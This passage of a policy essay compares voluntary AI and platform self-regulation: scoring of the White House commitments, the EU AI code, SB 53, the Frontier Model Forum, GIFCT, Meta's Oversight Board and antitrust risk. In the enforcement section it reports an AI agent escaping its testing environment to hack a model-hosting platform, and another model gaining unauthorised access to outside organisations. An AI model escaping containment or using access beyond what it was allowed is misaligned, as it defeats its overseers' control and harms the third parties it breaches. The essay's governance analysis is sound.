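The paper's text puts Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, because the companies had not promised to publish most of this information and have good reason to keep security details private. The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

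Some high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. All 16 got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government.

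The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the others. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on safety frameworks. But the companies with the largest safety teams were also the most likely to join. The scoring itself accounts for about three percentage points of the gap, because FMF membership was the main way to earn one of the 30 points.

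Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the pledge had changed the companies' conduct. They recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role in the industry, and require a public progress report after, for example, six months. The platforms' reviewers had asked for much the same in 2020.

### What the EU code requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code explains one way to meet these requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters as separately authored.

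The transparency chapter requires developers to fill in a standard form about each model, including its training data and energy use, and keep it for ten years. The copyright chapter requires them to respect machine-readable signals that web crawlers should not access a site, and to give rights holders a way to complain. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises both chapters. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and is by far the most demanding.

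If a developer has signed the safety chapter and its new model might help attackers break into company networks, the developer must have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before release. For each systemic risk, the framework normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.

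The developer then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It must allow a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or attackers may get around the safeguards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to find the risks acceptable before going ahead. Otherwise the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

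By the day of release, the developer should give the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and describes what would invalidate that justification. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour themselves. A developer that used no independent evaluator must explain why an exception applied. The AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim report.

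After release, the developer must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay their findings by at most 30 business days. These terms matter because companies have often given evaluators only limited access, which makes the tests less rigorous.

Suppose criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network. The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and ten days for reporting a death. The developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

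All this gives a regulator far more to examine than the White House or Seoul pledges did. The main weakness is that the developer still defines the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can question its reasoning, but the public may never see it. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. The platforms' reports under the disinformation code were often poor, but they were public, so Mündges and Park could read and grade them.

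### Who signed, and what refusal costs

Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other chapters for "overreach". It also noted that no Chinese developer was on the first list.

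Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the code.

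This changes the calculation that the platforms faced in January 2025, when a platform could save the entire cost of a fact-checking measure by dropping it. Suppose that an AI developer must spend 5 on safety to satisfy the law whether it signs or not, that signing brings legal certainty worth 2, and that staying out costs 1 in extra paperwork. Signing then has a net cost of 3, compared with 6 for refusing. But if Meta is right that the code goes well beyond the Act, signing might require spending 9, for a net cost of 7, and refusing would be cheaper. Refusing would also be cheaper if the Commission never checked on companies outside the code, because they could then do nothing and pay nothing.

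### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to comply with these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

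*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as the next step if those fail. The Commission nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. That is more than the number of companies that signed the code, so some recipients cannot have signed it.

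That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman had said providers should "get their house in order" and had mentioned the power to recall models.

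It is disputed whether the law covers these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The code is broader, since its signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised more than the Act can compel them to do. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could use only persuasion to hold the two companies to the code's standards, as it did with the platforms before 2025.

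The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That is about one compliance official for each company that received a request in August. A panel of 60 outside experts warns the office of systemic risks and advises it on tests. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who are all on the panel, helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter, so they know what it was meant to achieve but are not the most detached judges of whether it works.

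### The two EU codes compared

| | Disinformation code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Platforms and advertising groups in 2018, a wider group of signatories in 2022 | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Code or law first | The code came first, by four years | The law came first, by about a year |
| Freedom to choose | Signatories accept or refuse individual measures | Signatories accept or refuse whole chapters |
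| Cost of refusing | Uncertain, and so far apparently low | The company must prove compliance another way and may face more scrutiny |
| Who checks | An outside auditor every year, for the largest platforms | The AI Office, using developers' reports and its own evaluations |
| What the public sees | Detailed reports from each signatory | Summaries, where necessary |
| Penalty | Up to 6% of turnover, but only for breaching the Digital Services Act | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model, but only for breaching the AI Act |
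| Leaving | At any time | At any time |

The platforms wrote the vague 2018 text themselves, whereas the experts drafted the AI code and no developer could veto a paragraph. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the experts ran separate workshops for AI developers, and that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promoted the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

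Whether the code or the law came first probably matters more. The disinformation code began as a substitute for legislation and was fitted into the DSA later, when companies could respond by withdrawing commitments. The AI code was written to explain duties that already existed. Google could drop fact-checking from its commitments under the disinformation code, but a signatory to the AI code that drops the measure it finds most expensive loses the legal benefits of the whole chapter.

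The disinformation code checks compliance better because it has a yearly outside audit. Under the AI code, outsiders test models and review security, but each developer judges for itself every year whether it is following its own framework. The AI Office has to find any inaccuracies in those self-assessments with its small staff.

### California's SB 53

California chose a simpler way to give company promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours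 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The framework closely resembles the one companies promised in Seoul, and one document can serve several purposes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which combines the EU code's safety chapter with parts of SB 53 and of companies' existing policies.

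Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. This is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which breaking a framework had no legal consequence. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company subject to the law's full duties, and far less for the largest. The law sets no risk thresholds of its own and does not require an outside audit. A company can also weaken its framework at any time without penalty, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

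### Promises that developers changed

OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following May and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders could not check how much the team had received.

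Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a document on the model's safety tests until about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The accusation had no formal consequence, because nobody had the authority to decide whether an "experimental" model that the public could use counted as a release.

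Companies that loosen a promise most often cite competition as the reason. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It cited a global contest for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Two months later OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

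In February 2026 Anthropic went further and retreated from its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, on the grounds that rivals were not waiting. This is a serious reason, because if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But every developer can reason this way, as in the five-firm example, and a promise that holds only while rivals also hold back gives the least protection when competition is fiercest. TikTok had attached a similar condition to its fact-checking measures.

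SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made this change and did not prevent it. The EU code may limit the change's effect. Anthropic has signed its safety chapter, so the company is still committed to proceeding with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, whatever its competitors do. It must also send the AI Office any change to its framework within five business days of confirming it, and explain why it made the change. The AI Office could then ask whether a weaker framework still meets the code's "state-of-the-art" standard.

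## Who joins, who leaves and who pays

Any AI developer can sign the EU code, but GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) choose their members. GIFCT helps weak applicants improve until they qualify, while the FMF wants companies that can already show a record of safety work.

### GIFCT's six requirements

In its annual report for 2025, GIFCT lists six membership criteria and explains what it accepts as meeting each one:

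| Requirement | What GIFCT accepts |
|---|---|
| A ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity | An explicit prohibition in a public policy |
| Handling of reports and appeals | An explanation of how users can report content and contest decisions |
| Willingness to explore technical solutions | Use of automated moderation tools, or an interest in GIFCT's tools |
| Transparency | A regular public report that includes the number of removals |
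| Respect for human rights | A public commitment that cites the UN's principles and applies them to moderation |
| Support for civil society | An account of how the platform is seeking to work with outside groups |

Most of these require a company to publish something, so they are easy to check. The third and sixth are looser, since a platform can meet them largely by describing its intentions. None of the six limits how much terrorist content a platform may carry or how long the platform may take to remove it.

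If an applicant falls short, GIFCT's staff recommend changes and help draft the missing policies. They then review the company's human rights arrangements, and GIFCT, its members and its Operating Board confirm the admission. The staff's help is free and continues after the company joins. 4D Hype, a new platform for news and discussion that joined recently, said it did so to strengthen its systems against extremists.

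GIFCT had four members in 2017, 39 at the end of 2025 and, by its own count, 44 in November 2026. Newer members listed in its *Membership* include Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify. The number of independent companies is smaller, because GIFCT counts some subsidiaries separately. For example, GitHub was one of seven new members in 2025, although it belongs to Microsoft, a founding member.

Five of GIFCT's 39 members offered AI services. Anthropic joined in 2025, and by September 2026 every FMF member except OpenAI was on GIFCT's member list. The two bodies therefore have much the same large companies as core members, but GIFCT also has dozens of smaller ones.

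### Inside and outside the FMF

The FMF's entry rules are stricter. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also support outside research and have a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though it need not ever have delayed a deployment.

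A developer could be most of a year behind the leaders and still pass the Frontier Model Forum's capability test for membership. Under that test, a model counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would only have to beat those that were already in wide use in December 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has only six members. Its four founders admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024 and have admitted no one since. The important developers outside it include xAI and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Most of them have released the weights of at least some of their models.

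The FMF publishes its criteria and a list of members, but no list of applicants, invitations or rejections. There is no public evidence that any of the eight companies applied, so outsiders can only guess which refused to join, which failed to qualify and which the FMF never asked, though the guesses are better informed for some companies than for others.

xAI is the most conspicuous absentee. It was only just launching when the FMF began, and Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* remarked at the time that both xAI and Meta were missing. Meta joined within ten months. xAI has not, but it doesn't reject every safety commitment. It signed the Seoul pledge and the safety chapter of the EU code. In September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers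 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Elon Musk's long legal fight with OpenAI may have made a shared trade association unattractive to both sides.

Nvidia mainly sells chips, several FMF members are its customers, and its own models may not meet the capability test. Mistral has signed the whole EU code, so it has accepted terms that are, in at least some respects, more demanding than the FMF's. Cohere is the most likely to have refused to join, because its chief executive has complained about a "cartel", although he was talking about the planned standards authority, not the FMF.

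The FMF probably never asked the Chinese companies to join. Members have reportedly used its channel to detect copying by Chinese competitors, which would be hard to do if those competitors were members too. The FMF is also unsure what export control law allows its existing members to share. Unwillingness to make safety promises is a weaker explanation for their absence, at least for Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments.

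Releasing open weights doesn't by itself keep a company out, since Meta was releasing its main models that way when it joined. But open weights make some safety promises harder to keep. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that its developer often can't monitor how people use it.

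The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may start with an even smaller group. Its organisers do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, according to the Chinese summary by 李. These companies could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models to assess, and its organisers have not settled who can join. Some people in the industry worry that developers of open models would have little say in standards that might later apply to them.

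### X leaves twice

Twitter, since renamed X, withdrew from the EU disinformation code in May 2023 without giving a public reason. Elon Musk had bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed many of the people who dealt with harmful content. The report Twitter filed under the code early in 2023 was largely empty. The other signatories could have expelled it for that, but had not done so before it left.

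X left GIFCT in 2025, the same year GIFCT made membership dues compulsory. GIFCT says X left "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", but this doesn't explain much, because every other member has such efforts too. The dues may have contributed to the decision, though GIFCT doesn't connect the two events.

Neither body penalised X for leaving. The disinformation code allows any signatory to withdraw, and X's later fine under the DSA was for other failings. GIFCT thanked X for its contributions and said it looked forward to working together.

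X lost its founder's right to a seat on GIFCT's Operating Board, and GIFCT's *Governance* now gives the founders' seats only to Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. A company that leaves also loses access to the hash database. That loss matters less to a large platform with its own collection of known terrorist videos than to a small file-hosting service, so the companies whose departure does the most damage are also the ones that can leave most easily.

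The other members did not follow X out of either body. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the disinformation code and filed fuller reports in September 2023. They cut their commitments in January 2025, 20 months after X left the code, but the cuts had more obvious causes than X's exit, including the approaching audits. GIFCT has gained members since X left, and its board has added elected members.

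X signed the EU's revised hate speech code, which added little to X's existing legal duties. It left the disinformation code and GIFCT, which both required more.

X's departures nevertheless left gaps. The second TrustLab study of disinformation no longer covered X, which had had the worst result in the first. GIFCT's members can no longer count on X to share hashes when footage of an attack appears there first. GIFCT's defences still apply when people follow links from X to other services, so X gets some benefit from the work without contributing to it.

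### Dues and fees

GIFCT and the FMF are both small organisations, and both depend on the companies they are meant to improve:

| | GIFCT, 2025 | FMF, financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.76 million | $3 million |
| Members at the end of 2025 | 39 | 6 |
| Average income per member | About $96,000 | About $500,000 |
| Share of spending on programmes | 71% | 61% |
| Share of spending on administration | 27% | 35% |

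These averages do not show what each company pays. GIFCT's income includes outside contributions, and its Operating Board provides its operating budget, so the founders have presumably paid far more than a service like JustPaste.it. The FMF is funded by members' fees but does not publish how it divides them among members.

GIFCT spent about $3.24 million in 2025, roughly $520,000 less than it received. It spent only $215,588, less than 7% of the total, on incident response and the hash database, the two services for which it is best known. It spent more on its academic research network ($391,669) and on events and outside engagement ($347,193), and much more on member support ($1,226,367).

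The small sum does not prove neglect, because a database of short strings costs little to run and members' own staff do the expensive work of finding, reviewing and hashing videos. But it does suggest that lack of money is not what prevents GIFCT from publishing an error rate. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 sampled items, the work would take about 670 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $67,000, which GIFCT could have paid out of its 2025 surplus. Getting access to the original files would be harder than paying the reviewers.

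GIFCT introduced compulsory dues in 2025 to make its finances "more sustainable and equitable". This addresses free-riding, because members that use the shared tools now have to help pay for them. It also makes GIFCT a little less dependent on its three rich founders. But dues could deter small platforms, which have the most to gain from other companies' hashes and the least money to spare. GIFCT has not published its rates, but it gained a net five members in the first 11 months of 2026, so the dues have evidently not stopped its growth.

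Control of GIFCT has spread more slowly than its costs. The three remaining founders have permanent seats on the board, while Discord and Twitch hold elected ones. GIFCT is adding a third elected seat. If members fill all three, the board will have as many elected companies as founders for the first time, though Twitch is owned by Amazon and is not a small outsider.

The FMF requires a longer financial commitment. New members must promise to support its work for at least three years, which should discourage companies from joining for short-term publicity. For Amazon and Meta, that period would run until about May 2027. If the founders accepted the same minimum, their commitment ended in July 2026, and they could now leave freely.

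The FMF has only six members, so if all pay equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. Three of the six also plan to set up the standards authority, which will need its own funding. They may well pay for both, since the sums are trivial for companies of this size, but if they don't, the FMF has few other members to make up the shortfall.

### What Meta's trust protects

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The trustees must spend the money on the Board, and Meta cannot take it back. The Board can therefore still pay its staff after a decision Meta strongly opposes, such as an order to remove a prime minister's video. GIFCT and the FMF lack this protection because they rely on continuing payments from members.

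Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The press reported cuts at the Board in 2026, and that year Meta added a reported $13 million. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, describes this in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* as a "top-up" that secures the Board's operations through 2028, and says Meta renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations.

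The latest payment, $13 million, is small compared with the earlier ones. Meta meant the original $130 million to last six years, an average of nearly $22 million a year. At that rate, $13 million would last about seven months. To survive to the end of 2028, the Board will therefore need money left over from earlier payments, lower spending, or both.

An irrevocable trust also doesn't oblige Meta to pay again. Suppose a trust holds $60 million and the Board spends $20 million a year. In the first year, Meta can't seriously threaten the Board's budget. By the third, the money is nearly gone, and the members know that their colleagues' jobs depend on a decision by the company they are judging. This can affect them even if nobody at Meta mentions it. The Board has kept criticising Meta in public, so there is no sign that it has given in to such pressure, but the pressure increases as the balance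 falls.

An endowment would solve this problem. A trust would need $500 million to spend $20 million a year indefinitely from investment returns of 4% after inflation. Meta's three payments total $293 million, and the Board has already spent much of that. A cheaper solution would be for Meta to top up the trust every year so that it always held enough for the next three years. If Meta stopped paying, the Board would have time to find other funders, or at least finish its cases.

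One reasonable argument against a permanent endowment is that it would sustain a bad oversight body as easily as a good one. Fixed terms for members and a published review every few years would partly address this, and would be better than leaving the judgement to Meta, which has an obvious interest in the result.

No trust, however it is structured, can protect the Board's access to information or the range of cases it may hear. Meta could keep every financial promise and still refuse to answer the Board's questions about its news feed.

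### Does a small club raise the floor?

There is some evidence that joining GIFCT changes companies, because platforms have made human rights commitments or published their first transparency reports while working towards its membership criteria. GIFCT required more than good intentions on both points, and it offered something the companies wanted in return. By the arithmetic of the five-firm example, if a platform values membership at 8 and puts the burden of writing the missing policies at 5, it will write them.

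This is a limited counterexample to the view that such clubs merely certify companies that were already careful, since some of these platforms might have made the changes anyway as online safety laws spread. Companies also have less incentive to meet the criteria once they have been admitted. GIFCT helps members keep meeting them, but it has not announced expelling any member for failing to.

The FMF is less likely to have this effect, because a company must already have a track record of safety to join. Its members' high scores on the White House commitments may therefore mostly reflect which companies it admitted.

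Amazon and Meta offer a way to test whether membership helps. Both joined in May 2024, ten months after signing the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, but researchers could use archived documents to score Amazon and Meta just before they joined and again a year later, and do the same for companies that stayed outside, such as Nvidia and IBM. If Amazon and Meta improved much faster, membership or the preparation for it probably helped.

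A club might also influence companies that never join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the practices of leading AI firms are likely to become a benchmark for the rest. That is plausible where somebody enforces the benchmark, such as a large customer who asks every supplier for a safety framework. Otherwise a developer can ignore the FMF's guidance. Outsiders who do use the guidance are free-riding, but harmlessly, because reading a report takes nothing away from the FMF.

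Outsiders, however, cannot use the private channel. If an FMF member discovers a jailbreak that also works on xAI's models, xAI does not get the warning. Excluding companies that contribute nothing is a sensible answer to free-riding when the benefit is a commercial service, but it makes less sense when the excluded company's customers, and anyone they might harm, bear the consequences.

How much a small club can achieve also depends on the kind of harm. When one platform removes a terrorist video, fewer people see it, even if another platform leaves it up, so each additional member of GIFCT does some good. But suppose eight developers offer AI models good enough to help criminals write malicious software. Six belong to a club and refuse 95% of such requests, while the other two refuse 20%. If the six improve to 99%, most of the criminals will use the other two.

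The club does more good while its members' models are clearly ahead. If outsiders need nine months to match a dangerous capability, strict safeguards at the six leading companies keep it away from most criminals for about nine months, which gives other people time to repair their software. This delay is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee a lasting minimum of protection, and it gets shorter as outsiders catch up.

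Small membership helps because a few similar companies can agree to more than a large, varied group can. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) goes further and recommends direct agreements between individual developers. It considers the FMF useful for high-level principles and some information sharing, but argues that two developers could make binding commitments and exchange technical staff knowledge and resources. For example, they could agree to test each other's models before release. Such an agreement would bind them more tightly than anything the FMF has announced, but would leave out even more of the industry.

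## Government pressure and competition law

Technology platforms have faced both government pressure to cooperate and competition law that can stop them from doing so. European governments demanded joint action on terrorism and disinformation, but the US government turned against much of that work in 2025. An advertising industry body closed days after a platform brought a competition lawsuit over it. AI developers now face a similar mix of encouragement and legal risk.

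### The pressure before each founding

Each body followed a period of political pressure, but in most cases the companies had already begun some of the work:

| Body | Pressure | Companies' response | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | EU summit, 22–23 June 2017 | Founding announced 26 June 2017 | Shared hash database since December 2016 |
| GIFCT's reform | Christchurch Call, May 2019 | Plan for independence, September 2019 | The database and regular meetings |
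| Oversight Board | Cambridge Analytica scandal, March 2018 | Blueprint, November 2018 | A law professor's proposal, January 2018 |
| Disinformation code | European Commission's demand, April 2018 | Signed October 2018 | Facebook's fact-checking partnerships since 2016 |
| FMF | White House talks from May 2023 | Founding announced 26 July 2023 | Developers' own safety tests |

At the June 2017 summit, EU leaders said they expected the industry to set up a forum against terrorist content, and mentioned legislation "if necessary". The four founders of GIFCT announced it three days after the summit ended. They are unlikely to have planned it in that time, and they had been meeting European governments about the problem since 2015, so the leaders may have asked for something they knew was coming.

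On 21 July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised the White House, among other things, to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices. They announced the FMF five days later. In the announcement, they offered the FMF's support for the work of the G7, the OECD and a US–EU technology council, so they did not present it as a substitute for government action.

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed an oversight board to Facebook two months before the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook's scandals probably explain why Mark Zuckerberg adopted the idea. TikTok and YouTube, whose reputations had suffered less, decided against similar boards.

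The disinformation code is the clearest case of government pressure leading to self-regulation. The European Commission asked for a code by July 2018 and measurable results by October, and said it might propose regulation if it was dissatisfied. The code it got was late and vague. Government pressure seems to explain why companies created public, joint bodies better than it explains the safety work itself, much of which had already started.

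Founding an industry body did not prevent regulation for long either. In September 2018, 15 months after GIFCT's launch, the European Commission proposed a regulation requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The regulation has applied since June 2022.

### The reversal of 2025

If pressure strengthens voluntary schemes, they should weaken when it stops or changes direction. The United States provided a test in 2025.

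On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship of online speech. In February he threatened tariffs over foreign rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In August the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that censoring Americans to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) might break US law. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the DSA, and the others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

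The administration also used competition law. In July 2025 the Justice Department argued in a court filing that the main antitrust statute covers agreements that restrict "viewpoint competition". *Suppressing Rival Views Can Break Antitrust Laws, DOJ Says* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the filing helped an anti-vaccine group that accuses the Associated Press, the BBC and other news organisations of colluding with platforms to censor rivals. A month earlier, the FTC had allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy a competitor on condition that it did not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' politics.

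Platforms weakened several commitments in the same year. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States, the large platforms withdrew almost a third of their measures from the disinformation code, and X left GIFCT. In September, YouTube said it would allow back creators it had banned under old rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation.

Meta announced its changes two weeks before Trump took office, and the Commission published the shorter lists of commitments two days after he did. The companies cannot have been reacting to measures that the administration had not yet taken, though they may have anticipated them. When asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably", but he had an interest in taking the credit. The approaching audits also gave companies a reason to reduce their commitments.

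Some schemes held up. GIFCT gained members in 2025, and all the very large platforms that signed the EU's revised hate speech code that January stayed in it. These schemes dealt largely with terrorism or illegal content, while American officials mainly attacked work on misinformation and on lawful but offensive speech. Meta also kept paying fact-checkers in the EU after it stopped in the United States. Companies seem to have given way most where the new pressure was strong and no law required them to continue the work.

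### Censorship without a law

Civil liberties advocates object to informal pressure regardless of which party applies it. People can read a law that bans a kind of speech, oppose it and challenge it in court. But when an official privately urges a platform to remove a post and the platform does so under its own terms of service, the user has no law to challenge and may never learn that the official was involved.

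American law prohibits coercion of this kind but makes it hard to prove. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. A month later it rejected a case about federal officials' contacts with platforms over COVID-19 and elections, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused the removals they complained about. The court did not decide whether those contacts were lawful. That August, Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire.

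This is a good argument against secret requests and veiled threats, but not against all contact. An official who tells a platform that a post gives the wrong address for a polling station is helping voters. A formal order also doesn't guarantee better treatment of users. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security, gives the example of Gabon, whose authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. Publishing officials' requests and the platform's response to each would address much of the objection without ending useful contact.

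### The broadcasters' code

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, creates a different problem because it prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so firms cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits.

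Competition law can affect a voluntary code, as American broadcasters learned. From 1952 their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters, maintained programme standards and limits on advertising time. If every station in a city cuts its advertising from 16 minutes an hour to 12, viewers may benefit, but advertisers have a quarter less time to buy and will probably pay more for each minute.

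The Justice Department sued, arguing that parts of the code restricted the supply of commercial time. In 1982 a federal judge held that one rule, which limited advertising several products in a single short commercial, was illegal per se. The association settled and gave up the code. Minow and Minow write that this discouraged broadcasters from regulating themselves, and that some then showed adverts the code would have kept off the air.

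The broadcasters had written the code largely to satisfy another federal agency, the Federal Communications Commission, which required stations to serve the public interest. Approval from one agency, especially informal approval, does not protect companies from legal action by another.

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping adverts away from harmful content. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers left. In July 2024 the company, by then called X, announced that it was rejoining GARM. In August it sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott and withheld billions of dollars.

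The federation closed GARM within days, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case in March 2026, finding that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, notes that the judge also dismissed the case because X had not adequately alleged harm to competition.

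Even so, X got much of what it wanted when the federation settled in July 2026 and promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X is still appealing against other advertisers, and the Justice Department backed the appeal in August, MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports. The advertisers reply that X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

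GARM had been closed for 19 months when the judge ruled, so the cost of defending the suit mattered more than its merits. GIFCT and the FMF have small budgets, so they would also be vulnerable to a costly lawsuit.

GIFCT's design offers some legal protection, because a plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement when each member makes its own removal decisions. But a court might question how separate those decisions are, as critics who raise the "content cartel" objection do.

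### Sharing safety information

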